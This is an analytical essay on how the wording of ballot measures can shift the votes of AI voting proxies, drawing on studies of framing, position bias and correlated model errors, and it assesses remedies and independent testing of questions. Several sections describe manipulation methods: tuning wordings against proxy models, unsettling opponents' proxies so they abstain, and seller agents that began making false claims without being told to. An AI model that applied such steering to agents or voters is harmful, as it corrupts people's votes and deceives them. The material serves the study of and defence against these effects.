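In a simple model, the strength of the proxies' views limits how far a drafter can move the result. Let *t* be a proxy's leaning towards "yes", inferred from its principal's record and the measure's substance, and let *d* be the shift that the wording adds. Both are in log-odds, so a *d* of 0.5 turns an even chance of "yes" into 62%. The proxy votes yes if *t* + *d* is greater than zero.

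Suppose the leanings follow a normal distribution centred on zero, so that the proxies would split evenly on neutral text. The standard deviation of *t*, or its spread, then describes how much information the proxies have about their principals. With a spread of 1, about two-thirds of the proxies' estimates of the chance that their principal favours the measure fall between 27% and 73%, so most are uncertain. With a spread of 3, the same share falls between 5% and 95%, and many estimates are close to 0% or 100%.

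A *d* of 0.5 changes the vote of every proxy whose *t* lies between −0.5 and 0. That is 19% of proxies if the spread is 1 and 6.6% if it is 3. If proxies cast 20% of all votes and everyone else ignores the wording, the overall share voting yes rises by 3.8 points in the first case and 1.3 in the second. The table gives the same calculation for a weaker and a stronger wording. These numbers are illustrations, since nobody has measured *t* or *d* for real proxies.

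| Wording shift *d* | Proxies that flip, spread 1 | Change in yes share | Proxies that flip, spread 3 | Change in yes share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 9.9% | 2.0 points | 3.3% | 0.7 points |
| 0.5 | 19% | 3.8 points | 6.6% | 1.3 points |
| 1 | 34% | 6.8 points | 13% | 2.6 points |

In Virginia, where 51.7% voted yes, an opposing wording with a *d* of −0.5 would have reversed the result if proxies had a spread of 1, but not if they had a spread of 3. None of the shifts in the table would have changed the result in Missouri or Maryland, where the winning side had 62%. But close votes aren't rare. The winning side had 55% or less on 13 of the 48 Swiss measures described earlier.

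The calculation is close to the worst case for a given *d*, because it assumes the average proxy is undecided. If the proxies leaned towards "yes" by 2 on average, with a spread of 1, the same wording would flip fewer than 2% of them. But the calculation compares a loaded text with a neutral one. The drafter's leverage is the largest change in the vote that a drafter can cause by substance-preserving changes alone, so it depends on the whole range of wordings available. If one side's wording could shift the proxies by 0.5 and the other's by −0.5, the choice between them would decide 38% of the proxies' votes at a spread of 1, or 7.7 points of the total.

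### When proxies change sides together

The table assumes that a wording shifts every proxy by the same amount in the same direction, but a drafter gains only from the part of the shift that proxies have in common. If the wording instead shifted each proxy by a different random amount, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5, about 15% of proxies would still change their votes at a spread of 1. Half of those would move each way, so the result would stay the same.

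A reversal rate, such as the closed models' 4.2% in POLI-SHIFT, doesn't measure the size of that common part. If proxies cast 20% of votes, a 4.2% rate could mean that 4.2% of proxies flip on every measure, all in the same direction. That would move the yes share by 0.8 points, which would matter only in a very close vote. The same rate could also mean that every proxy flips on 4.2% of measures, or about one in 24, and none flips on the others. On those measures, the yes share would move by 20 points, enough to turn Maryland's 62% in favour into 42%. The average movement over many measures is the same in both cases.

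Proxies that share a model and have little on record come closest to all flipping at once, because the spread of *t* is small. If they cluster around −0.25 with a spread of 0.1, a *d* of 0.5 flips 99% of them. On another ballot measure, where they cluster around −1, the same *d* flips practically none.

*Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) suggests that choosing proxies from different companies might give voters only weak protection against the effects of wording. The experiment gave 82 models from 11 families an imaginary vote in which anyone who picks option A survives, while those who pick B die unless enough other people pick it too. One version opens with the safety of A. The other emphasises that everyone will survive if more than half choose B. Each model answered each version 20 times, without seeing any other model's answers.

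The models chose B in 4.3% of trials with the first version and 68.8% with the second. The share rose in all 11 families, across competing companies, by 10 percentage points in DeepSeek's models and by 100 in Mistral's. Wang and Zhang call the two versions logically equivalent, which is right except perhaps for an exact tie. But a reader of the second version has to work out that A is always safe, so the two versions resemble ballot summaries that emphasise different true facts. The models were also answering for themselves about a fictional disaster, and wording may shift their votes less on a real measure.

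Models also tend to make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other or contradicts it. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such case. Kohli converts this into an effective number of independent votes:

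effective number = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *k* is the number of models and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors. With nine models and a *ρ* of 0.39, the effective number is 2.2. Adding more models can't raise it above 1/*ρ*, or about 2.6.

Copies of a single model are even more alike. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), the errors of forecasting agents running on the same model had an average correlation of 0.68, which made ten of them worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. Better models may not add variety either, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies.

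Kohli's correlation gives a case between the two extremes. Suppose each proxy has a 4.2% chance of flipping, all flips go the same way, and the flips of any two proxies have a correlation of 0.39. The share that flips averages 4.2%, but it varies from measure to measure with a standard deviation of about 12.5 percentage points, or 2.5 points of the total vote. With a million independent proxies, the share would hardly vary. This too is an illustration, because Kohli's correlation is for errors in judging sentences, not changes of vote, and different principals' records would make proxies less alike.

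*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that whether models agree too much depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent models. Two models that both succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones will agree often, even if nothing else connects them. When Kohli accounted for difficulty using three levels, it explained only about 7% of the panel's shortfall on his main dataset.

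The objection applies more strongly to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes/no questions. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models. If each had answered 50% to every question, their errors would have correlated perfectly without any shared view of the world. The reason for the agreement matters less to a drafter, because a title that makes most proxies vote yes produces the same count whether they share a bias or just find the measure equally hard to judge.

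Hall imagines a market in which three systems control 80% of the proxy votes cast for shareholders. Someone who wanted a proposal to pass could then study those three systems instead of millions of investors.

### Testing wordings before the vote

Researchers measured reversal rates with wordings they wrote to compare models. A drafter who wants to win can test many versions on the models that proxies use and keep the most favorable one, so the average effect of a wording understates the effect the drafter would get.

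Suppose the wordings a drafter could defend in court shift proxies by zero on average, with a standard deviation of 0.25. A drafter who tests ten and keeps the most favorable would shift proxies by about 0.38 on average, and one who tests a hundred by about 0.63. At a spread of 1, those shifts flip 15% and 23% of proxies, or 3.0 and 4.7 points of the total vote if proxies cast 20% of votes. Most of the gain from a hundred tests comes from the first ten. A judge would see only the chosen wording, which might look no more slanted than the ones the drafter discarded.

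These figures assume that the drafter can tell which wording is best. If the errors in the tests are as large as the real differences between the wordings, the wording that tests best does so partly by luck and produces only about 70% of the shift. The drafter can remove much of that error by repeating the tests, which is easily done with a model. A bigger obstacle is that the drafter lacks access to the principals' records. The tests would have to use invented principals, and a title that wins over invented Republicans may not win over real ones.

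Online shopping offers some evidence of what a rewrite can achieve. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) showed AI shopping agents a page of eight products. They ran 200 trials for each of eight product types, shuffling the positions each time. Another model, instructed not to invent features, then rewrote one product's description to appeal to the agent. The researchers repeated the 200 trials with the same shuffles, so any change in the product's share came from the new description.

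The rewritten product's share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. The share didn't change significantly in three-quarters of the combinations of product and model, and it rose by 9.0 to 23.6 points in the rest. A seller who tested each rewrite and used only those that worked would get the large gains and avoid any losses.

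If the rewritten products began with an eighth of the purchases, the average gains correspond to shifts of roughly 0.2 to 0.4 in log-odds, and the largest gain to about 1.4. A *d* of 0.5 therefore looks plausible for a tested rewrite, at least in shopping. The agents had no information about the customer's preferences, so they resembled a proxy with an empty record. A seller also has more freedom than the author of a ballot title.

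Endorsements had a larger effect than the average rewrite. An "Overall Pick" badge from the shopping platform raised a product's chance of selection from 10% to about 20% with GPT-4.1, 24% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 43% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. If proxies responded to a trusted body's endorsement in the same way, a drafter allowed to print one on the ballot could gain more from it than from choosing the wording.

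Allouah and colleagues rewrote each description once. In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) had competing sellers rewrite descriptions over many rounds. They used ten real data tools for Amazon and ten for Instagram, each with a seller agent that could replace the tool's description (up to 300 characters). Each seller's only goal was to get its tool chosen more often, and in every round it saw how often buyer agents had chosen each tool.

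Under all five seller models, sellers came to claim in their descriptions that their tools provided data the tools usually failed to return. The most capable tool lost at least ten percentage points of its share in seven of the ten combinations of seller model and platform. Under four of the models, buyers still mostly found tools that worked. But when the sellers ran on Gemini 3.8 Flash, they copied one another until buyers could no longer tell the tools apart by their descriptions. Buyers then chose by position in the list, and on Amazon their success rate fell from 89% to about 30%, barely above the 28% expected from random choice.

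Many of the added claims were false, so this doesn't measure what rewording alone can do. But nobody had told the sellers to exaggerate, so an official who asked a model for a title that would win more proxy votes might get a misleading one without intending it. The buyers' fallback to list position also suggests that if both sides tuned their texts until they sounded alike, a proxy with no other information might choose by the order of the options.

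An interested party can steer votes this way only if it controls the text. In blockchain organisations, members often write their own proposals. *Voting Biases in Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Governance* (2026) used language models to look for wording in such proposals that suggested how to vote. A sizeable minority of proposals seem to contain it, since ChatGPT found none in 53% of the proposals it read and Llama 3.3 found none in 73%. The researchers treat a suggestion as a feature of the text, not as proof that the writer meant to steer anyone or succeeded.

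A wording that worked in tests can also stop working when the model changes. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, Allouah and colleagues found that the model's preference moved from the bottom row of the page to the top. A legislature that fixes a ballot question in August can't be sure which models will read it in November.

### What a fuller record changes

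In the simple model, a fuller record helps because it widens the spread of *t*, leaving fewer proxies near the point of indecision. How much it helps depends on what the record contains. In *Generative AI voting*, Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2024) had language models vote as real people in three US presidential elections and in a participatory budget in the Swiss town of Aarau, where residents chose among 33 projects. They scored each ballot by the share of the person's pairwise preferences that the model reproduced.

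The score averaged 84.5% for the presidential elections, 28% for a survey in Aarau that offered five hypothetical projects, and under 6% for the real vote on 33 projects. A yes/no measure has only two options, as the elections did, but 84.5% may still overstate how well a proxy would do on one, because the American profiles could include the person's party.

Majumdar and colleagues also removed parts of the profiles to measure how much each affected the match with people's choices. Removing attitudes to different kinds of project reduced the match the most, by 18.1%, while removing political interests reduced it the least, by 3.5%. A few relevant statements may therefore protect a principal better than a long record of general political views. The woman in Maryland has talked at length about school funding, but this may do little to steady her proxy's vote on district maps.

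In *LLMs as survey respondents*, Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl (2026) varied the length of the record directly. They gave GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Mistral 4 Small about 20%, 50% or 80% of a real person's answers to a survey and had them predict the rest. The two surveys, on automated cars and light electric vehicles, had 21 or 22 questions each.

Predictions improved markedly when the share of known answers rose from 20% to 50%, and usually improved less when it rose from 50% to 80%. The researchers compared the models with a simple program that found the earlier question with the most similar text and copied its answer. The models usually did better than this program, but not on the electric-vehicle survey when only 20% of answers were known, where they did no better.

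Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl suggest that a model with little information may rely on surface similarity between questions. If a voting proxy did this, a drafter could influence which of the principal's past statements it used. Suppose a principal has said she values fairness in school funding and distrusts politicians who change rules in their own favour. A title containing "fair representation" resembles her first statement, while one containing "removal of limits on the legislature" is closer to her second. Both titles could describe the same amendment but lead to opposite votes. This is an inference from the survey results, because the researchers never reworded the questions.

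They also found that each model tended to give higher or lower ratings than people did on certain questions, however many earlier answers it had. On such a question, all the proxies that use the same model would lean the same way. A longer record can make their answers more varied without bringing the average back to that of their principals. The surveys were about vehicles, and the errors might be larger or smaller on political questions, but the finding is a reason not to assume that a long record removes a model's own tendencies.

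### Proportional counting and one-sided errors

Majumdar and colleagues claim, based on a test on the Aarau budget, that a fair counting method can make the result resilient even when individual proxies are often wrong. The standard method funds the projects with the most votes until the money runs out. Equal shares, a proportional method, gives each voter control of an equal part of the budget, which she can spend only on projects she voted for. A project wins if its supporters can pay for it together.

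The match between the winners chosen by AI voters and those chosen by people averaged 69.9% under equal shares and a second proportional method, reportedly 31.6% higher than under the standard method. Equal shares elects more projects, which can raise the match by itself. With the same number of winners, the advantage was 22.8%.

Majumdar and colleagues attribute the stability of equal shares to cheap and medium-priced projects, which need little support to win and so keep winning whoever votes. In Aarau, 84% of the winners stayed the same even with 80% of the voters missing. This stability protects the result from mistakes, but partly because the result doesn't depend much on who votes. The researchers urge caution about comparing the two methods' stability.

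The claim doesn't show what would happen if the errors all favored one side. Suppose 1,000 voters are evenly divided on a measure and their proxies are 85% accurate. If the 150 errors split evenly, the result is still 500 to 500. If they all turn no votes into yes votes, the result is 650 to 350, even though the proxies are still 85% accurate. A drafter chooses wording to try to produce the second result.

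Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026), two of whom also worked on the earlier paper, note in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* that counting many votes averages out random errors, but not errors that run in one direction within a group. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a small Llama model predict the presidential votes of respondents to the American National Election Studies. Individual accuracy stayed near 85%, but the predicted vote share of some demographic groups was wrong by 10 points or more. Including some personal details in the profiles made these group errors larger. For example, leaving out education reduced Claude's largest error for any educational group by 64%, without making its individual predictions less accurate.

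A proportional method such as equal shares could still limit the damage from a loaded text in a budget vote. Suppose 1,000 voters, 200 of them represented by proxies, share 50,000 francs equally. A drafter who persuaded every proxy to back the same projects would direct at most 10,000 francs. Under the standard method, 200 extra votes could put an expensive project ahead of its rivals and use far more of the budget. But a cheap project would be easier to get funded under equal shares. One costing 5,000 francs would need only 100 supporters who hadn't yet spent their 50 francs, or half of the proxies.

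None of this helps with a measure like Maryland's Question 3, because an amendment passes or fails as a whole and can't be divided in proportion to the votes.

### The missing experiment

To estimate how far a drafter could move the result, researchers would have to give proxies real people's records and change only the wording of the measure. Most of what they need already exists. The format that Fulay and colleagues used for their delegates would work, but the voters in that study were fictional, so the new experiment would need volunteers who agree to share a record and then vote on the same measures themselves.

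Each measure would need at least four texts with the same legal effect. The first would be neutral, and the second would be a plain paraphrase of it, to show how often proxies change their votes for no political reason. Supporters would write the third and opponents the fourth, both in wording a court would accept. The Missouri and Maryland lawsuits provide examples to work from, but the measures should be new, because a language model may have learned the results of old ones.

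The researchers would run every proxy on every text several times, using models from different companies and records of different lengths. They would count the flips in each direction separately and record which proxies flip together. Each volunteer would see one randomly chosen text before voting, so that the researchers could compare the shift among proxies with the shift among people.

In a further part of the experiment, supporters and opponents would each test as many wordings as they liked on one group of principals' proxies. The researchers would then try each side's best wording on a second group that neither side had used. The difference in votes between the two wordings would directly estimate how far a drafter could move the result. Using a second group would keep lucky results in the first from inflating the estimate.

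In an experiment, the number of measures would matter more than the number of principals. A thousand principals are enough to detect a wording that flips 6.6% of proxies on one measure. But if all proxies flip together on 4.2% of measures, an experiment with 20 independent measures has a 42% chance of missing the effect, however many principals take part. With 100 measures, that chance falls to about 1%.

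## What makes a proxy's vote steadier, and what does it cost?

Position bias is the easiest influence on a proxy's vote to remove, because no principal wants it to count and swapping the order of the answers shows how large it is. The effect of a loaded word is harder to remove, because the proxy needs another description of the measure to compare with the drafter's. Most remedies require extra runs of the model, and some make the proxy abstain more often.

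### Averaging over orders and letters

On a yes/no ballot, two runs are enough to cancel the advantage an answer gets from being listed first. The proxy reads the measure once with "yes" first and once with "no" first, then averages the log-odds of "yes" across the two runs. If the first answer is labelled A and the second B in both runs, averaging also cancels any preference for either letter. These are the only two possible orders, so the average can't depend on which one the drafter chose.

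Five options can be listed in 120 orders, and the 24 projects in the Zurich experiment can be listed in about 6 × 10²³. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023) uses far fewer orders by rotating the list one place at a time until every option has appeared once in each position. This takes only as many runs as there are options. *BayesBench* (2026) proves that averaging over these rotations removes position bias exactly if each position adds a fixed amount to an option's probability.

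In *Bits or permutations?*, Khan, L and Misri (2026) found that averaging over rotations of the option list removed only about half of the answer changes caused by option order in two very small Qwen models. They gave each model 1,200 multiple-choice questions and compared its average over four rotations of the original list with its average over four rotations of the reversed list. The two averages led to different answers on 19% of questions for the smaller model and 15% for the larger, compared with 42% and 28% when each answer came from a single order.

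Averaging also requires probabilities, but some commercial models return only a written answer. If such a model writes "yes" in one order and "no" in the other, the two answers tie. The proxy can then ask the model many times in each order to estimate the probabilities, or it can ask its principal.

An answer that no longer depends on order can still be wrong. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) studied 41 versions of language models on 12 benchmarks. Combining each order with its reversal made the answers change less often, but partly because the models settled on the same wrong option.

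An operator who runs a small model locally can offset the extra computation of a second option order by compressing the model. Khan and colleagues stored each parameter in 6 bits instead of 16, which cut the data read in each run to 39%. Running both orders on the compressed model therefore read less data than running one on the original, and the accuracy of the two models rose by 4.1 and 3.2 percentage points. Compressing further, to 4 bits, made the smaller model choose the letter A 78% of the time, which is the kind of bias that averaging over orders is meant to remove.

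### Averaging over paraphrases

With *s* again standing for content, let *c* be a shift that every paraphrase shares and *e* a random shift that differs from one paraphrase to the next:

log-odds of "yes" = *s* + *c* + *e*

Averaging over 20 paraphrases divides the typical size of *e* by the square root of 20, or about 4.5, but does not change *c*. If *e* has a standard deviation of 1, its average has a standard deviation of about 0.22. If Virginia's phrase "restore fairness" adds 0.5 and every paraphrase keeps the claim in some form, the average still includes the full 0.5.

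The random part can be large. Helm and Priebe (2026), in *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*, had ten models play shoppers and asked them in 50 different phrasings whether they would buy sneakers. For the nine models with usable estimates, the results imply that rephrasing shifted a shopper's log-odds of buying with a standard deviation of 0.9 to 2.5. Between 9% and 48% of that variance was common to all the shoppers, so a single paraphrase could push many of them the same way. These figures may be high for a proxy with a fuller record, because the shoppers had only five personal details each and "running shoes" is not quite the same product as "sneakers".

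Averaging a proxy's votes across phrasings makes the result depend less on any one phrasing, but it doesn't necessarily make it more faithful to the principal. In *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), eight models answered questions that had right answers. The majority answer across paraphrases was right less often than the answer to the original wording in six of the eight models, and the difference was never more than 2.6 points.

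### A restatement from the legal text

To remove a shift that all the paraphrases share, the proxy needs a text that doesn't come from the ballot title. Its operator could have one copy of a model read the statute and describe, without adjectives or statements of purpose, what the law would be if the measure passed and if it failed. Another copy would read this description and the principal's record, then vote.

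The copy that votes should never see the ballot title, because models are bad at ignoring what they have read. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) tested this on 65 yes/no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. The study gave GPT-4.1 and a small Qwen model each case with and without the person's race and gender. The table shows the average gap in log-odds between a model's answer and the one it gave without seeing those details.

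| What the model received | Qwen-2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Race and gender, no instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Instruction to ignore them | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Instruction to answer as if it didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Redacted version in the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Some of these instructions reduced one group's average advantage over another, but all of them moved individual answers further from the blind ones. The answers moved closer to the blind ones only when the model was shown the answer of a fresh copy that had received only the redacted case.

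The operator should build this separation into the software. Christian and Mazor let the models consult a fresh copy and told them to ignore race and gender, but GPT-4.1 did so in only 24% of cases. In a second experiment, on disputes between the user and someone else, GPT-4.1 accepted the blind copy's verdict 83% of the time when it favoured the user and 76% when it didn't. A proxy that can reconsider the blind vote may bring back the influence that the operator removed.

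For Maryland's Question 3, a restatement could have mentioned the Declaration of Rights, which both ballot texts left out. But the same legislature wrote the statute, including the word "clarifying". Legal text can also leave out what voters most want to know. A law that sets district boundaries typically lists counties, precincts and census blocks, and a voter can't tell from the list which party would gain. The restating model would have to find such facts elsewhere and choose which to include, as the drafter did.

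The model that writes the restatement may have leanings. If every proxy from one company reads the same restatement, any slant in it shifts all their votes in the same direction, giving the company the influence that the ballot's drafter had. Using several companies' models would help only where their leanings differ. Publishing the restatements before the vote would let both campaigns object to them, and a lawyer could check them cheaply because each measure needs only one, however many people vote on it. Nobody appears to have tested whether proxies vote more faithfully when they read a restatement.

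### Removing sponsors and party names

Deleting a name takes less judgement than rewriting a summary, but it can remove information the principal would want her proxy to use. A loyal Democrat, for example, may want her proxy to give weight to who proposed a bill. Christian and Mazor also note that a decision is sometimes fairer when the decision-maker knows a fact than when the fact is hidden.

The proxy could settle this by asking her once, before any vote, whether sponsors should count. If she says yes, it should take the full list of sponsors from the legislature's records and ignore the ballot's selection. In the flood-defence example, it would then read the names of both the Democratic and the Republican senator, and the drafter would gain nothing by printing only one. She could also name the groups whose advice she trusts, so the proxy could check their published recommendations. This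 would protect her from an invented endorsement like the one Hall added to the Disney proposal.

If she says no, deleting the names may still not be enough, because a model can identify a well-known measure from the remaining text and associate it with its backers.

### DeFrame

A different approach shows the model the opposite wording instead of hiding the original. Lim, Kim and Whang (2026), in *DeFrame*, designed the method to reduce social bias that depends on how a question is put. It takes four calls to the model:

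1. The model answers the question as asked.
2. It rewrites the question with the key phrase reversed, for example "Should the claim be rejected?" in place of "Should the claim be approved?"
3. It reads both versions and writes a one-paragraph guideline for answering them consistently and without bias.
4. It checks its first answer against the guideline and revises it if necessary.

The researchers tested DeFrame on eight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. One benchmark, BBQ, describes a situation involving two people and asks, for example, which one was acting irrationally. The text doesn't give enough information to tell, so the right answer is always that it can't be determined. DeFrame reduced the models' average bias by 93%, and the gap in bias between positively and negatively worded questions by 92%.

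Those figures probably overstate how much DeFrame would help with a vote. Its instructions for writing the guideline recommend answering "cannot determine" when evidence is insufficient, which is the right answer to every BBQ question in the experiment. A proxy following the same advice would abstain whenever its principal's record contained too little evidence. The guideline must also state that identity traits never affect the answer, but a principal's age or religion may be part of why she holds a view.

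Lim and colleagues' yes/no decisions are closer to a ballot. The study measured how much the models favoured women over men, or the reverse, and how much this preference changed when "reject" replaced "approve". The average change fell from 0.17 to 0.07 in log-odds, but mostly because of one model, Qwen-2.5-7B. Without it, the average fell only from 0.08 to 0.07. The change grew in three of the eight models. The measure compares how the models treated men and women, so it doesn't show how often decisions reversed.

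For a single vote, the useful part of DeFrame is the reversed question, which could reveal whether the proxy leans towards "no". The operator would have to replace DeFrame's guideline with one that bases the vote on the principal's views and the measure's effects, and nobody has tested that version.

### A test for differences that survive rephrasing

Helm and Priebe developed a statistical test for comparing two messages, which could be two ballot titles. Many personas read several paraphrases of each message. For each pair of paraphrases, the researchers average the difference in "yes" answers over all the personas, and then average these differences over the pairs. To test whether chance could explain the result, they reverse the signs of randomly chosen differences and recompute the average, many times over. If few of the recomputed averages are as large as the original, the difference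 between the messages is unlikely to be an accident of phrasing.

Common tests go wrong here because they treat the personas as independent, although all of them read the same paraphrases. Helm and Priebe split the sneaker paraphrases into two halves, which should not differ. With 50 personas, a standard test found a difference in more than half of the trials for most models, instead of the expected 5%. The new test never found one in more than 8% of trials.

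Extra runs help more when they add new paraphrases than when they repeat the same ones. With 50 personas, switching from 5 paraphrases run 20 times each to 20 paraphrases run 5 times each raised the chance of detecting a real preference between sneakers and boots from 16% to 67% for one Mistral model. Part of that gain comes from how the significance test works. It compares the observed result with the results of flipping the signs of the differences, one per paraphrase. Five paraphrases allow only 32 patterns of signs, and two of these always give a result as large as the observed one, so the p-value can't fall below about 6%. Meeting the usual 5% threshold takes at least six paraphrases.

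An auditor could use this test to check whether a supporter's title wins more proxy votes than an opponent's, as long as the paraphrases keep the disputed phrase. The result would apply only to the model tested, since a Mistral and a Qwen model of the same size preferred different footwear. It also wouldn't help an individual principal, because a test across many voters can show that a title shifts votes but not how her proxy should vote.

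### A rule for when not to vote

A stability rule protects the individual principal by letting the proxy vote only if its answer holds across a stated set of wordings. Otherwise the proxy asks her, and abstains if she doesn't reply. *Beyond prompt brittleness* (2024) applied a strict test of this kind to models' own views on 239 policy statements. To pass, a model had to give the same answer when the statement was paraphrased or the answer labels were inverted, and the opposite answer when the statement was negated or reversed.

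For the vote on petrol leaf blowers, an operator could write five restatements of the measure, put each in both option orders, and ask each in both directions ("adopt the ban" and "keep the present rule"), for a total of 20 wordings. With a threshold of 18, the proxy would vote only if at least 18 of its answers favoured the same outcome.

The principal who once complained about noise had log-odds of 0.4 in favour of the ban, and the model added 1 to the log-odds of answering "no". Her proxy therefore opposes the ban in all ten "adopt" wordings and supports it in all ten "keep" wordings. Because the count is tied, the proxy refers the question to her. A neighbour who has campaigned against leaf blowers might have log-odds of 3, which become 2 or 4 depending on the wording. His proxy supports the ban in all 20 wordings, so it votes for the ban.

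Real answers are less regular. The table shows how often a proxy would vote at each of three thresholds if each answer independently favoured the proxy's usual side with the probability in the first column.

| Chance that one wording gives the usual side | 16 of 20 | 18 of 20 | All 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 99.7% | 92% | 36% |
| 90% | 96% | 68% | 12% |
| 85% | 83% | 40% | 4% |
| 80% | 63% | 21% | 1% |
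| 70% | 24% | 4% | 0.1% |

Requiring all 20 answers to agree would stop most proxies from voting, even fairly reliable ones. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that models changed their answers to 15% to 30% of benchmark questions when the questions were paraphrased. If ballot measures were similar, a proxy that needed unanimity would refer 45 to 90 measures to its principal on a ballot of 300, and usually one or none on a ballot of three. Each of her replies would become part of her record, and Hall's delegate was harder to persuade once it had written principles.

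The operator also has to choose the wordings carefully. In tests reported by Kreutner and colleagues, random typing errors disturbed 48% of Llama-3.3-70B's answers, nearly as many as reversing the options did. If the set of wordings included careless variations, the principal would get questions for no good reason.

Repeated runs can also agree on a vote that doesn't reflect the principal's views. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) uses a rule that scores an answer on agreement between repeated runs, stability under paraphrase and support in the supplied text. The model abstains if the average shortfall exceeds 0.55. An answer with perfect agreement and stability but no support in the text has a shortfall of only 0.33, so the model still gives it. A proxy could likewise return the same vote 20 times because all the wordings share a premise or because the model has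 a strong bias toward one option. Running the same wordings with an empty record would help to expose that bias. If the vote is the same, the agreement is little evidence about the principal.

### Making opponents' proxies abstain

A drafter facing proxies with a stability rule no longer has to win over opposing proxies. It's enough to unsettle them.

In a hypothetical example, 100 people oppose a measure, and their proxies vote against it in 95% of wordings. A slanted title lowers this to 85%. If each proxy read a single wording, votes against would fall from 95 to 85 and votes in favour would rise from 5 to 15, improving the drafter's margin by 20 votes. Under the 18-of-20 rule, votes against would fall from 92 to 40 if none of the principals replied. Almost none of the lost votes would become votes in favour, but the drafter's margin would still improve by 52.

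A lower threshold is safer in this example. The drafter gains about 17 votes when the threshold is 16 of 20, but would gain almost none if the proxies followed the majority of their 20 answers, because 85% is still far above half. However, a simple majority would let a proxy vote when only 11 of its 20 answers agreed, which is weak evidence of what its principal wants. The calculation assumes that the answers are independent and that the title affects every wording. An operator can limit the drafter's gain by taking most of the wordings from the legal text and both campaigns' descriptions, so that the official title affects only a few.

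Experiments on other tasks suggest that wording can change how often models abstain. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), models judged claims against evidence. When the evidence was neutral, gpt-oss's abstention rate rose by 41 percentage points if a user insisted on the claim. Gemma's fell by 32 points, also on neutral evidence, if a confident statement was presented as its own earlier reply. Some of the rise may have occurred because the insisting user asked for confirmation, which a model can't give without evidence.

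Who benefits when a proxy abstains depends on how votes are counted. In Minnesota, a constitutional amendment needs a majority of everyone who votes in the election, so leaving the question blank has the same effect as voting no. Opponents of an amendment therefore gain when a supporter's proxy abstains, but supporters gain nothing when an opponent's proxy does.

### Checking the question before the vote

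Safeguards on the ballot itself would protect people as well as proxies. Missouri law requires a ballot summary that is neither intentionally argumentative nor likely to create prejudice for or against the measure, and the judge applied that standard when he removed "gerrymandered". Rules like this deal with the most obvious loaded terms, but the drafter still largely chooses which true facts to include. Enforcement in court also depends on someone suing in time. In Virginia the ruling came after the vote, and in Maryland ballots were already in production.

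The United Kingdom checks referendum questions earlier. The Electoral Commission, an independent public body, must advise on whether a question proposed under the national referendum law is intelligible. It tests the question on members of the public in interviews and group discussions, and consults campaigners and language experts. Parliament makes the final decision.

For the 2016 referendum on EU membership, the UK government first proposed to ask "Should the United Kingdom remain a member of the European Union?", with the answers "yes" and "no". The Electoral Commission was concerned that the question named only one outcome and attached "yes" to it. It recommended adding "or leave the European Union" and replacing the two answers with "Remain a member of the European Union" and "Leave the European Union". Parliament accepted the change.

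The new answers would also prevent a language model's lean towards the word "no" from helping either side. They wouldn't remove any preference for the first option or for the status quo. The Commission's interviews can show that readers find a question confusing or one-sided, but they aren't designed to measure how many votes a wording changes.

A commission could also test its questions on language models. It would give the proposed question and a rival version to the models that proxies use, along with records from volunteers, and apply Helm and Priebe's test. Testing 20 paraphrases of each question on 50 records, with five repeats, would take 10,000 answers per model, which is far less work than recruiting thousands of people for an experiment.

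The official who drafts the question shouldn't run these tests, since in Missouri that official belonged to the party that had drawn the map. The companies that sell proxies shouldn't run them either, because they have an interest in good results, although the testers would need their help to use the same model versions as the proxies. An independent electoral commission working with outside researchers seems the best choice. The United States has no national body with this role, so a state could create its own commission or a court could appoint an expert.

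If drafters could use the test freely, it would help them find the most favourable wording. The commission could therefore accept only a few submissions per measure, keep its records and paraphrases private until after the vote, and report only whether a question passed the test. It would need to repeat the test if a company replaced its model before election day.

If a question works well for people but badly for models, rewriting it to suit the models could make it harder for voters to read. The commission could instead leave the ballot unchanged and require proxies to consult their principals on that measure.
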